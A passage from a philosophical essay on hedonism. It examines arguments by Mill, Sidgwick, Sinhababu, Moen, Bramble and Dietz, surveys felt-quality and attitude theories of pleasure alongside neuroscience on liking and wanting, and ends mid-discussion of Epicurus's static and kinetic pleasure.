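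The third step looks like a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what holds of each member of a group holds of the group. Sidgwick objected that many desires, each for a different part of the general happiness, do not add up to anyone's desire for the whole. Mill explained in an 1868 letter to Henry Jones that he had meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then the sum of them must be a good. Sayre-McCord thinks this works if people who want to be happy see happiness itself as good, since they must then admit that it is also good when someone else has it. An egoist could deny this by saying that he values *his* happiness, not happiness in general. But this dispute matters more to utilitarians than to hedonists about well-being, who need only the claim that each person's happiness is good for that person.

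The crucial step in the argument for hedonism is the claim that people desire only pleasure for its own sake. Mill admitted that some people seem to love virtue for itself, and that misers seem to love money that way, though money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". He explained that people first want such things as means to pleasure, come to associate them with it, and end up wanting them for themselves. By then, he said, the money or the virtue has become part of the person's happiness.

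If happiness is pleasure, a pile of gold is not part of it, although the miser's delight in the gold may be. If happiness instead includes whatever a person wants for its own sake, then by definition people want only happiness, but happiness is no longer the same thing as pleasure. Mill tried to connect the two by claiming that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact. Sayre-McCord calls his own defence of the proof only "more than half-hearted", largely because he cannot accept this psychology.

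Even if Mill were right about what people desire, it would follow only that we had no evidence of any other good. Other goods could still exist, just as Jupiter had moons before anyone had a telescope to see them.

### Sidgwick's cool hour

Sidgwick could not use Mill's argument, because he thought people do desire things other than pleasure. In *The Methods of Ethics* he asked instead what they judge worth desiring after careful reflection:

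1. Nothing is good in itself apart from conscious life.
2. Conscious life includes feelings, and also relations between the mind and other things, such as knowing the truth, contemplating beauty and acting freely or virtuously.
3. On reflection, these relations are not desirable in themselves when we separate them from the feelings that go with them.
4. So only desirable feeling, which is what Sidgwick meant by pleasure, is good in itself.

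Sidgwick's argument, unlike the cradle argument, directly addresses the rival goods. He also considered a hard case, a man who would rather know a painful truth than half-rely on comforting fictions. He granted that such a man is not choosing the pleasanter state of mind. But he thought that when we "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he borrowed from Joseph Butler, we can justify the importance we attach to truth only by its tendency to make sentient beings happy. He added that ordinary people praise knowledge, art and even virtue roughly in proportion to the happiness they expect from them. He also challenged anyone who believes in several ultimate goods to explain how to weigh them against each other.

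The argument depends on the third premise, which some people, including Moore, reject after equally cool reflection. The woman who wants the truth about her missing brother could reflect for as long as she liked and still not care mainly about how it would make anyone feel. The rough proportion between praise and happiness doesn't settle the matter, because we would expect the same pattern if knowledge were good both in itself and for its effects. Sidgwick's challenge about weighing is fair, but hedonists face a smaller version of it when they weigh pleasure against pain.

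### Looking inward

If careful people disagree about what is good, perhaps they should trust their judgements less. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, concedes that hedonism is counterintuitive and argues that our intuitions are not worth much:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
2. Moral disagreement is widespread, so moral error is too.
3. Where error is widespread, we should keep only beliefs that come from reliable processes.
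4. Introspection is a reliable way of learning what our experiences are like, and it reveals that pleasure is good.
5. No other process reliably tells us that anything is good.
6. So we should believe only that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from that.

Sinhababu's most vivid example of moral disagreement comes from the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu doubts that such disagreements come mainly from different beliefs about the facts. People who already think that men should rule women, for instance, readily believe that women are less rational.

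He says that we can tell pleasure is good by attending to it, just as we can tell that our experience of lemon yellow is bright by attending to that experience. In a footnote he adds that he sometimes doubts this, but that eating or drinking something nice convinces him again.

One problem is that English speakers commonly use "good" as a synonym for "pleasant", as LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield (2023) note in *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure*. Someone who notices that a massage feels good may have noticed only that it is pleasant. Sinhababu answers with a theory of moral feelings, on which pleasant feelings such as hope and delight represent things that share their pleasant character. If that theory is right, delight is accurate when it represents pleasure as good. But he outlines the theory without defending it, and anyone who thinks that a person can accurately delight in justice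 for its own sake will reject it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that if value is something over and above the natural world, being directly acquainted with a feeling does not acquaint anyone with this further, non-natural property of it.

Sinhababu treats rival goods more carefully than Mill does, concluding only that we should *doubt* that knowledge or friendship is good in itself. Suppose someone who has lost faith in her intuitions gives each of four other possible goods a 20 per cent chance of being good in itself, independently of the rest. The chance that none of them is good in itself is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so she should still think hedonism is probably false. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu defends the stronger view that pleasure is the only good thing. To get from unreliable intuitions to that view, he also needs some reason to think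 that other goods are unlikely to exist.

### Goods that usually bring pleasure

Hedonists have looked for that reason in the fact that nearly everything on their rivals' lists tends to be enjoyable. Some use it to explain why people *believe* in other goods:

1. Friendship, knowledge and achievement usually bring pleasure.
2. Because they do, people come to think of them as good in themselves, whether or not they are.
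3. A belief that people would hold whether or not it was true is not evidence.
4. So the common belief in these goods is no evidence against hedonism.

The second premise has some support, since people do sometimes come to treat a means as an end, as Mill's miser does with money. However, most people who think about the miser agree that he is mistaken, whereas people who think about friendship rarely conclude that valuing it for its own sake is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Hedonism* asks what evidence there is that pleasure causes the belief in other goods, and whether it is the only cause. One could equally argue the reverse, that people overrate pleasure because it so often leads to achievement and friendship.

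Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism reconsidered*, points to the evolutionary and other advantages of being disposed to believe in goods besides pleasure. People who value their friends for themselves probably keep them longer. But evolution also gave us our liking for pleasure, so a critic can turn this explanation against hedonism. Moen (2012), in *Because it feels good*, replies that explaining what pleasant feelings are for does not remove their value. A pluralist, someone who believes in several basic goods, can say the same about friendship. Sinhababu has a better answer. He argues that natural selection favoured accurate introspection, and that we recognise pleasure's goodness as a by-product. This works only if introspection does reveal that goodness.

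Crisp has also argued from agreement. He says few serious thinkers have denied that innocent pleasure is good, but they have always disputed the value of things like deep personal relationships. The Stanford entry gives two reasons to doubt how much weight this agreement deserves. Most of these philosophers were men in societies that left the care of relationships largely to women, and Western philosophy comes from an unusually individualistic culture. Crisp's appeal to agreement is also in some tension with his argument that people's beliefs about value are products of habit and evolution.

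Moen uses the same fact about enjoyment to explain the goods themselves, not just people's beliefs about them. His argument has two premises:

1. Pleasure is good in itself.
2. Nothing else is, because we can explain the value of every other supposed good by its contribution to pleasure or to the relief of pain.

One can explain why freedom is good by saying that free people usually enjoy their lives more, but there seems to be no further explanation of why pleasure is good. Moen thinks that if several unrelated things are good in themselves, as pluralists claim, then pluralists have to explain the coincidence that these things are all useful for producing pleasure.

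Pluralists can fairly easily explain why people usually enjoy things such as friendship and knowledge. People tend to enjoy what they think is good, so if these things are good and people recognise this, they will usually enjoy having them. Pluralists also don't have to accept that every explanation of why something is good ends with pleasure. They can say that friendship is good because of what it is, just as hedonists say about pleasure.

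The hedonist may then appeal to simplicity, as Nelson (2020) does in defending an austere hedonism about well-being. On this view, there is no reason to believe in five basic goods if one will do. Hurka, in *Value Theory* (2014), sees no reason to expect the facts about value to be austere. Simplicity is a good reason to choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well, but pluralists think hedonism fits it worse. So Moen's argument improves on Mill's by offering an account of every rival good, but it will persuade only those who already find that account as plausible as the pluralist's.

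### What leaves experience unchanged

Another way to rule out rival goods is to show that nothing can benefit people unless it affects their experience. Heathwood appeals to the idea that nothing benefits a person who is wholly unmoved by it, but this supports only the claim that nothing is good for a person unless she enjoys it. Perhaps enjoying real friendship is good for her because both the enjoyment and the friendship matter.

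Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, tries to exclude this mixed view as well. His argument begins with death:

1. If something could benefit or harm a person without affecting her experience, it could do so after she died.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm a person after she has died.
3. So nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting her experience.
4. The likely explanation is that benefiting and harming people simply consist in affecting their experiences.
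5. If so, they probably consist in affecting pleasures and pains.

Bramble supports the second premise with the examples of Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who suffered a good deal and became famous only after their deaths. If posthumous fame were good for people, their enormous fame should mean that their lives were not so unfortunate after all, but it doesn't seem to. He admits that this is not decisive, because posthumous benefits might exist but always be slight, though he sees no principled reason why they would be.

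The obvious objection to the first premise is that the dead no longer exist, so nobody is left to benefit. Bramble asks why that should matter if things can benefit people without affecting their experience. He argues against the mixed view by imagining someone who has both pleasure and fame, then loses the fame without ever finding out. If the fame was part of what benefited her, she is now worse off although her experience is exactly the same, which contradicts the third step.

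This argument closes more of the gap than any earlier argument, but not all of it, because Bramble takes the last step, from experiences to pleasures, for granted. Two people might have equally pleasant afternoons, one in a warm bath and the other finally understanding a proof. The second person's experience might still be better for her because of what understanding is like. Someone who thinks so can accept everything Bramble says about death and still reject hedonism. His argument also concerns only well-being, so it gives no reason to think that Ross's two worlds, in which the virtuous and the vicious change places, are equally good.

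Hedonists also can't easily combine Bramble's argument with Heathwood's. Heathwood's argument requires every benefit to engage the person, and to guarantee this a hedonist should say that pleasure consists in liking or wanting an experience. But a person's attitude to an experience might change while the experience felt just the same, so Bramble concludes that a hedonist who requires every benefit to affect how things feel should treat pleasure as a feeling. He defends that view with evidence that people are often wrong about their own feelings. This makes his position hard to combine with Sinhababu's too, although Sinhababu notes that even Eric Schwitzgebel, the leading sceptic about introspection, accepts that we can tell when we are in serious pain.

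### The paradox of hedonism

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, someone who comes to believe it may end up with less pleasure than before. Butler wrote in 1726 that a person wholly absorbed in self-love could have no happiness at all, and Mill similarly wrote of his own depression, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism.

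The paradox of hedonism may be just a fact about human psychology. People are poor at predicting what they will enjoy, and watching oneself for signs of enjoyment tends to spoil it. Butler's deeper explanation was that pleasure comes from getting things we want for their own sake, so someone who wants nothing but pleasure has no other wants to satisfy. Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, points out that unselfishness helps only a little. A person who cares only about pleasure, her own and other people's, might enjoy seeing a friend enjoy a hike, but she could not enjoy a hike of her own, and if everyone were like her, nobody would enjoy the hike.

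Dietz turns this into an objection to hedonists who also think that only what is good for someone is worth wanting for its own sake:

1. Rational people do not want a thing for its own sake if they believe it is not worth wanting for its own sake.
2. So rational people who believe that only pleasure is worth wanting for its own sake will want nothing else for its own sake.
3. People who want nothing else for its own sake will get much less pleasure.
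4. Other things being equal, we should reject a theory of value if rational people who believed it would get much less of what it counts as valuable.
5. So, other things being equal, we should reject hedonism.

The usual reply is to reject the fourth claim, because a standard of value need not guide deliberation. Trying hard to sleep tends to keep insomniacs awake, but sleep may still be what they need. Similarly, hedonism could be true even if everyone would be happier disbelieving it. R. M. Hare, Peter Railton and Derek Parfit made similar replies on behalf of consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts by their results. Mill thought that people should love virtue for itself and follow it from settled habit, without thinking of pleasure, because habit is more dependable.

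This reply seems right to the extent that hedonism is a claim about what is good and not advice. But a hedonist who accepts it may have to hope that people don't take her theory to heart. Railton's work also suggests a way to avoid this problem, which is to hold that a rational person can believe that only pleasure is good and still want other things for their own sake. Ines could be a convinced hedonist and still want the sauce to be right for its own sake. Dietz defends the link between belief and desire against such cases, but he allows that his objection doesn't apply to certain sophisticated versions of hedonism. He also argues that the theory that a good life consists in getting what one wants faces similar trouble, since someone who wanted only to have her desires satisfied would have nothing to satisfy.

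How serious the paradox of hedonism is depends on whether Butler was right about pleasure. If, as he thought, enjoying something means getting what one wants, then even a hedonist with no human weaknesses would face the paradox. If pleasure is simply a feeling, a drug might produce it in someone who wanted nothing but pleasure, and the paradox would be only a practical difficulty.

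## What makes an experience a pleasure

A hot bath, a good joke and a friend's success can all give pleasure, but they don't seem to share a single feeling. The bath feels warm and makes you drowsy, the joke surprises you, and news of the friend's success may cause no sensation at all. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem. It matters to a hedonist who wants to add these pleasures together, because the hedonist needs to know what makes each of them a pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), Sidgwick could find no constant felt feature in his own pleasures, so he defined pleasure as feeling that the person having it apprehends as desirable.

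Most later answers are either felt-quality theories, on which an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels, or attitude theories, on which it is a pleasure because its subject likes it, wants it or is pleased by it.

The word "pleasure" also covers several things. Heathwood's *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (2007) distinguishes pleasant sensations, such as those of a massage, from enjoying what one is doing and from being pleased that something is so. A man on his way home can be pleased that he will soon be there, but he can't enjoy being home until he arrives. Heathwood was pleased that the Boston Red Sox had won the World Series, but reports having no pleasant sensations at the time.

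### One feeling or many

Early in his career, Moore thought that pleasure was one definite feeling, the same in every case. Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, replies that "there simply is no such feeling". Elsewhere he contrasts the warm, dry, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cool, wet, invigorating pleasure of a cold beer on a hot day.

In *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, Bramble (2013) thinks that a view close to Moore's can survive this comparison. On his theory, the sunbather and the beer drinker share a distinctive pleasant feeling, but it comes in tiny amounts scattered throughout the experience, each almost too faint to notice by itself. If two people listen to Bach and only one enjoys it, the pleasant feeling runs through her experience and not the other's. He suggests that an orgasm may be the same feeling, felt suddenly and in a large amount.

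Bramble explains why people overlook this feeling by citing a story Eric Schwitzgebel tells about himself. When Schwitzgebel's wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again, he sincerely examines himself, finds no anger and tells her so. But he admits that she is usually right in such cases. If people can miss their own anger, they might well miss a fainter feeling. This weakens Feldman's objection, but it isn't evidence that the feeling exists. It also makes Bramble's theory hard to test, because he would expect people to look for the feeling and not find it.

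Other philosophers think that pleasures feel alike only in a more general way, which they call hedonic tone. Roger Crisp compares pleasure with colour. Seeing red and seeing blue share no particular colour, but both are experiences of colour, and in the same way drinking a beer and listening to Bach can both feel enjoyable. Shelly Kagan compares pleasure with loudness, which is a dimension of sound rather than a kind of sound, and along which sounds as different as rain and birdsong vary. Aaron Smuts says simply that pleasures feel good, and offers metaphors such as a "warm glow".

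Crisp compares pleasures to colour experiences, but Bramble objects that colour experiences are alike because they are all visual, whereas pleasures can come through any of the senses. Against Kagan's comparison of pleasure to loudness, Bramble points out that a tune at zero volume can no longer be heard, whereas someone who gets bored in a park can lose all her pleasure in sitting there and still have the experience of sitting there. Temperature might serve Kagan better than loudness, since bathwater can be neither warm nor cold and still be bathwater. Warmth and cold are also opposites, which would help with another of Heathwood's objections to felt-quality theories. He asks how one feeling could be the opposite of another, when middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo, for instance, are not opposites.

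Ivar Labukt suggests that pleasure may be more than one kind of experience, so the calm of a bath and the thrill of winning could be different pleasant feelings. This fits what people notice in themselves better than Bramble's theory does, but it doesn't explain why both feelings count as pleasures. If they count because people want them, Labukt's suggestion comes close to an attitude theory. If they count because they are good, a hedonist can no longer say that they are good because they are pleasures.

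Even if felt-quality theorists find the quality that all pleasures share, they must still explain why it matters. J. N. Findlay objected in 1961 that if pleasure were just a quality of experience, like loudness or sweetness, it would be an accident that people seek it. David Sobel finds it comic to claim that one feeling is intrinsically better than all others, like insisting that chocolate is a more valuable flavour than strawberry. Irwin Goldstein's answer to Findlay's objection is that people seek pleasure because they recognise that it is good. But animals seek pleasure too, and this answer may credit them with too much thought. Bramble's answer to Sobel's objection is that a pain still hurts even if its subject doesn't mind or notice it. He thinks there is no further explanation of why the pleasant feeling is good and the sound of Ella Fitzgerald's voice is not, and that none is needed.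 Hedonists who think that explanations of value end with pleasure can consistently say this, but it won't persuade anyone who can imagine being indifferent to the feeling.

### Being pleased that something is so

Feldman identifies pleasure with an attitude, which he calls attitudinal pleasure. He says he can't define it, but describes it as welcoming some state of affairs or being glad of it. The sunbather's warmth is a pleasure because he is pleased to be feeling it. The beer drinker and the Red Sox fan are each pleased about something different, so the three can share an attitude without sharing a feeling.

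One difficulty is that this attitude seems to require thoughts that many creatures lack. Feldman argues that his dog Pippin's tail-wagging shows that she takes pleasure in the fact that they are about to go for a ride in the truck. Sizer (2013), in *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, doubts that mice have thoughts of this kind, although nothing in their brains or behaviour suggests that they are less capable of pleasure than dogs. Feldman could require less of the attitude, so that it amounts to a bare "yes" to whatever is happening, but Sizer points out that it would then be hard to tell apart from hedonic tone.

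The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two further problems. First, someone can be in a good mood without being pleased about anything in particular. Second, depression dulls pleasure in nearly everything at once, and antidepressants can restore it, whereas no illness removes all of a person's beliefs but leaves her other attitudes intact. Pleasure therefore seems less like belief, to which Feldman compares it, and more like a bodily condition that can become attached to different objects.

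### Wanting what one feels

Heathwood uses a more familiar attitude, desire. He reaches his definition by correcting simpler ones:

1. *A sensation is a pleasure if its subject wants to have it.* But someone cleaning a wound with alcohol may want the sting, because it shows that the alcohol is working.
2. *A sensation is a pleasure if its subject wants it for its own sake.* But a man may long for the taste of a cereal he loved as a child, finally get it, and find it far too sweet.
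3. *A sensation is a pleasure if its subject wants it for its own sake while having it.* But someone might be smelling roses without realising it, and be wishing that he could smell roses.
4. *A sensation is a pleasure at a given time if its subject wants, at that time and for its own sake, that this very sensation be occurring.*

Correspondingly, a sensation is unpleasant if its subject wants it *not* to be occurring. Pleasantness and unpleasantness are then opposites because wanting something and wanting its absence are opposites. Heathwood adds that hedonists should count unpleasantness as bad, not just pain. He imagines a torturer who puts her victims in itchy jumpers and feeds them rotten food, but is careful never to cause anything strictly called pain. These experiences still seem bad for her victims.

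Feldman describes a scientist who makes himself dizzy for his research, loses interest in the research, and goes on wanting the dizziness for its own sake. Feldman thinks the feeling may still not be pleasant. Heathwood replies that anyone attracted to dizziness in this way likes it, and so finds it pleasant, however strange that seems to the rest of us. He points out that his own mother can't stand vindaloo, but that this doesn't show that he doesn't enjoy it.

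A harder case for Heathwood comes from L. W. Sumner, who describes someone who welcomes pins and needles because the sensation is interesting. Heathwood answers that a person who wants a sensation because it is interesting doesn't want it for its own sake. But people also say they want sensations because they are pleasant, and by the same reasoning they wouldn't want those for their own sake either. Heathwood interprets such remarks as predictions: "I want a beer because it will be pleasant" means roughly that I want one because I will want the taste when I get it. He admits that, on his theory, when someone is already enjoying the taste, it is pleasant because she wants it, and not the other way round. Most people would say she wants it because it is pleasant, and Heathwood accepts this as a drawback of explaining pleasure in terms of something else.

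Aydede (2014), in *How to Unify Theories of Sensory Pleasure*, objects that Heathwood's definition, like Feldman's, requires more sophisticated thought than animals and infants seem capable of. A rat may want cheese, but it is much less clear that it can want its own taste sensation to be occurring, since that seems to require thinking about its sensations.

Pallies and Dietz argue against all attitude theories in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*. In their example, Bob loses his job, walks home through freezing rain, breaks a toe, loses his girlfriend and cries himself to sleep. Twin Bob's day feels exactly the same, down to the self-belittling thoughts, but he has the opposite attitudes to it. If wanting and liking have no feel of their own, attitude theorists must allow that Twin Bob could be having a delightful day. If wanting and liking always come with a characteristic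 feel, then all pleasures involve that feel, and attitude theorists face the heterogeneity problem too. An attitude theorist can accept the first result, but I suspect few readers can make sense of a delightful day that feels like Bob's. The heterogeneity problem therefore gives less reason to prefer attitude theories than their defenders have supposed.

### When hedonism becomes a theory of desire

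Attitude theories also raise a problem for hedonism. If pleasure consists in getting what one wants, then saying that pleasure is the good seems to imply that getting what one wants is the good, which is what the hedonist's rivals, desire theorists, believe. Heathwood (2006) accepts this result in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*. He argues that the most plausible versions of hedonism and desire theory are the same theory, because pleasure is the "subjective satisfaction of desire", which means wanting something and believing that one has it.

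Heathwood's theory leaves out part of what desire theorists have usually believed. On his theory, Van Gogh's posthumous fame did him no good even if he had wanted it, because he never believed that he had it. Someone whose friends secretly despise him can still have all the satisfaction of being loved. Hedonists would agree with both verdicts, but Heathwood's theory replaces their explanation of them. Someone who became a hedonist because she thought there was something good about how pleasure feels would have to accept that the feeling would be worthless if nobody wanted it.

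A hedonist can avoid the merger by denying that liking is a kind of wanting. Derek Parfit's "hedonic liking" and Feldman's attitudinal pleasure are both meant to be attitudes distinct from desire. But neither philosopher explains his proposed attitude in simpler terms, so without desire their accounts lack much of what made Heathwood's informative.

### Absorption and mixed theories

Gilbert Ryle, writing when behaviourism dominated psychology, denied that pleasure is an experience. He argued that a man who enjoys digging does not also have a separate glow of pleasure caused by the digging. "His digging was his pleasure," Ryle wrote. On this view, enjoying something means doing it wholeheartedly, without distraction or contrary inclination. The idea owes much to Aristotle's claim that pleasure completes an activity.

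Ryle argued that if pleasure were a feeling, it would draw our attention away from the music we are enjoying. This doesn't follow, because a feeling might direct our attention to the music and not to itself. His account also works best for absorbing activities such as digging. Justin Gosling complained that the writers who followed Ryle neglected good moods. Ryle's account neglects them too, and someone can be in a good mood while doing nothing in particular.

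More recent philosophers have tried to combine feelings with attitudes. Pallies, in *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, describes a theory that Eden Lin developed but did not endorse. It holds that a sensory pleasure consists of a sensation and a favourable attitude to that sensation, and that the attitude itself feels like something. The pleasures of sunbathing and eating peanuts can then feel alike even though the sensations don't. Pallies doubts that this helps, since a feeling of favouring seems no easier to find than a feeling of pleasure.

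Pallies appeals to dispositions instead. In the weaker version of his theory, an experience is pleasant for someone if it feels a certain way and she is robustly disposed to want experiences that feel that way, for their own sake, once she becomes aware of having one. Chocolate is pleasant for her because its creamy sweetness tends to make her want it. An experience can have this power even when nobody is attending to it, just as sugar is soluble even when it is dry. Pleasures don't all have to share a single feeling. But people can differ in their dispositions while their experiences feel exactly alike, so this version doesn't rule out Twin Bob.

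Aydede calls his own view adverbial because he thinks pleasantness is a way of having a sensation, much as fastness is a way of dancing. A waltz and a tango can both be fast, but nobody can inspect the fastness apart from the dancing. He thinks pleasantness consists in how the brain processes incoming sensory information, for example by preparing the body to act and creating a bias towards more of the same sensation. Because this doesn't require thinking about one's sensations, a rat or a baby can feel pleasure. A drawback is that Aydede leaves much of the account for neuroscience to fill in.

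### Four cases

Four cases show where the theories disagree. The first is Feldman's sunbather. The second is a football fan who is pleased that her team won but feels nothing in particular. The third, from Daniel Haybron, is a man who lives with a whining refrigerator. After a while he stops noticing the noise, even when he asks himself how he is feeling. When it stops, he notices the glorious silence and realizes he has a headache. The fourth is a woman who keeps pressing a button that stimulates her brain but says she isn't enjoying it much.

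| Theory | Sunbather | Fan who feels nothing | Unnoticed whine | Button-presser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pleasant feeling (Bramble) | Pleasure | No pleasure | Unpleasant | Little pleasure |
| Hedonic tone (Crisp, Kagan, Smuts) | Pleasure | No pleasure | Unpleasant | Little pleasure |
| Several feelings (Labukt) | Pleasure | No pleasure | Unpleasant | Little, unless the urge is itself a pleasant feeling |
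| Being pleased that something is so (Feldman) | Pleasure | Pleasure | Not unpleasant | Little, unless she is pleased about something |
| Wanting the present sensation (Heathwood) | Pleasure | Pleasure, on his wider theory | Not unpleasant | Depends on whether she wants this sensation or only the next press |
| Wholehearted activity (Ryle) | Pleasure, if he is absorbed in basking | A disposition, not an experience | Unpleasant only if it disturbs what he does | Pleasure, if she presses wholeheartedly |
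| Sensation plus an attitude with a feel (Lin) | Pleasure | No pleasure | Not unpleasant | Little pleasure |
| Disposition to want the feel (Pallies) | Pleasure | No experience to assess | Unpleasant, if noticing it would make him want it to stop | Depends on what she wants, as for Heathwood |
| Way of processing a sensation (Aydede) | Pleasure | Outside the theory | Unpleasant, if his brain still treats it as bad | Unclear |

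The fan who is pleased about a result without feeling anything is the best case for attitude theories. A felt-quality theorist can reply that she merely approves of the result, or that she would feel pleasure if she thought about it. That is plausible, but it implies that her being pleased has no value for a hedonist until she feels something.

Bramble thinks that refrigerator noise noticed only when it stops refutes attitude theories, because nobody can dislike an experience he is entirely unaware of. The relief when the noise stops doesn't prove that it felt bad beforehand, since the silence might be pleasant only by contrast. A headache that someone doesn't notice at first is better evidence that something was wrong, but it may have become unpleasant only when he noticed it. Heathwood and Feldman have answered Bramble in very different ways, and *Unknown pleasures* (Bramble 2020) argues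 that neither answer works. An attitude theorist could also count what the person would want if he noticed the noise. Bramble replies that this fails for experiences that noticing would change, such as the pleasure of losing oneself in a task.

The dispute matters for Ines, who stays busy partly to avoid thinking about her worries. Haybron observes that tense people often discover their tension only when someone massages them. Suppose Ines's 40 units of pain include only the pain she notices, and unnoticed tension adds another 20. On a felt-quality theory, her net pleasure falls from 50 to 30, and Tomas, with 35, has the better week. On Heathwood's theory, tension she is wholly unaware of doesn't count, so she stays ahead.

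### Electrodes in the brain

The button-presser has real counterparts. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the animals switch on the current themselves. By Sizer's account, rats with an electrode in the medial septum, a region near the middle of the brain, preferred the current to food, water, sex and caring for their young, and would have starved if nobody had removed them. Olds later reported that some rats pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 24 hours. He and Milner believed they had found a pleasure centre.

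The rats' behaviour showed that they would work for the current, but not that they enjoyed it. People can at least say what they feel. The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave similar devices to patients in New Orleans. One young man, known as B-19, pressed his button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure, warmth and strong sexual arousal. Another patient said that the current felt good, as if he were approaching an orgasm, but that he could never reach it and was pressing frantically partly to get there.

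These cases suggest that the urge to press can be much stronger than the enjoyment, which doesn't fit the simple story of a pleasure button. They don't quite fit the table's imaginary presser either, since both men described some pleasure. The reports are also poor evidence. Heath studied a few seriously ill people, and he treated B-19 in an attempt to change his homosexuality, which would be indefensible today.

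### Liking and wanting

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found a way to study animals' enjoyment separately from their urges. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In a study published in 1998, they used a toxin to destroy up to 99 per cent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of rats' brains associated with reward. The rats stopped eating on their own and would have starved without help. But when the researchers put sugar solution directly into their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. In later experiments, mice with unusually high dopamine pursued sweet food more eagerly but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

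Berridge calls the two processes "wanting" and "liking", in quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. "Wanting" depends heavily on dopamine. "Liking" depends on small areas that Berridge calls hedonic hotspots, where the brain's own opioids play a large part. Sizer adds that dopamine activity rises while an animal approaches its goal and drops just before the animal reaches it, when the opioid system takes over. This helps explain how a person addicted to cocaine can crave the drug intensely and get little euphoria from it. The 2016 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Berridge's case as persuasive, but notes that most of the evidence came from invasive experiments on rodents and that the findings were getting more complicated.

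The separation of "liking" from "wanting" rules out some simple theories of pleasure. Richard Brandt proposed that an experience is pleasant if it makes the person want it to continue, but an addict's craving seems to meet that condition without being pleasant. Heathwood can answer this objection more easily, because his theory requires wanting the present sensation for its own sake, and an addict may want only the next dose. He has since specified that the wanting must be genuine attraction. But if genuine attraction turns out to be what Berridge calls "liking", Heathwood no longer explains pleasure by desire in the ordinary sense. Aydede has a similar problem, because the brain process he identifies with pleasantness includes both a push towards more of the stimulus and an appraisal of it. If one can occur without the other, he must say which makes a sensation pleasant. Sizer concludes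 that "pleasure" refers to two things, the excitement of pursuing something and the satisfaction of getting it.

Other experiments count against the idea that every pleasure is an attitude to a particular thing. People who see a smiling face too briefly to be aware of it may like a drink more afterwards, as if the good feeling had attached to the nearest object. The Stanford entry suggests that pleasure might therefore be a welcoming state that can exist without an object.

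None of this settles whether pleasure is a feeling or an attitude. "Liking" could be the brain's way of producing a pleasant feeling, or it could be an attitude of welcome, and a rat might lick its lips in either case. Lip-licking also doesn't show whether the rat feels anything, or whether what it feels is good. A hedonist has to add the judgement that the feeling is good, and also decide whether both of Sizer's facets count. If only "liking" counts, some of what Ines takes for pleasure, such as her excitement in the hour before the restaurant opens, may be worth nothing in itself.

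## Epicurus on static and kinetic pleasure

Epicurus held that anyone with no pain in the body and no trouble in the mind is already enjoying the greatest possible pleasure. Most other hedonists would put such a person at zero on the scale of pleasure and pain, because she feels neither. If Epicurus was right, she is at the top of the scale, and an exciting evening would add variety to her life but no further pleasure.

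Epicurus called freedom from pain in the body *aponia* and freedom from trouble in the mind *ataraxia*. According to ancient reports, he classed both as static pleasures, the pleasures of a settled condition, and distinguished them from kinetic pleasures, or pleasures "in motion", such as joy. Scholars have disagreed since at least the 1930s about how he distinguished the two kinds, and a few doubt that he made the distinction at all.

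### What survives

Epicurus reputedly wrote more than three hundred works, but very little survives. Wenham (2009), in *On Cicero's Interpretation of Katastematic Pleasure in Epicurus*, lists the surviving texts as three letters, two collections of short sayings, and fragments of a long work, *On Nature*, from under the volcanic mud at Herculaneum. Epicurus doesn't mention static pleasure by name in any of these texts.

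In the *Letter to Menoeceus*, which Diogenes Laertius copied out in full, Epicurus says that we do everything in order to be free from pain and fear. By the pleasure that is our end, he means "the absence of pain in the body and of trouble in the soul", not drinking bouts, sex or expensive fish. Three of his *Principal Doctrines*, a set of forty maxims, concern how much pleasure there can be. In the third, he says that pleasure is at its greatest when all pain is gone. In the eighteenth, he says that once the pain of want has gone, bodily pleasure can vary but not increase. In the nineteenth, he says that unlimited time would contain no more pleasure than limited time.

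The names "static" and "kinetic" depend heavily on one sentence that Diogenes Laertius quotes from Epicurus's lost work *On Choices*. There Epicurus calls calm and freedom from pain static pleasures, whereas joy and delight, in the usual translation, "are seen to consist in motion and activity". Diogenes Laertius also quotes Metrodorus, Epicurus's closest colleague, who thought of pleasure both as static and as kinetic.

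The Greek of the sentence from *On Choices* is uncertain. Scribes originally wrote in capitals without accents, so *energeia*, the word translated as "activity", could be singular ("in activity") or plural ("activities"). A. A. Long and David Sedley, who edited a standard collection of texts from the period, prefer the plural and think Epicurus is calling joy and delight "kinetic activities". A copyist might also have written *energeia* instead of *enargeia*, "clear evidence", a mistake found at least twice in the manuscripts of another of his letters. Wolfsdorf considers this correction in *Epicurus on Εὐφροσύνη and Ἐνέργεια (DL 10.136)* but keeps the plural.

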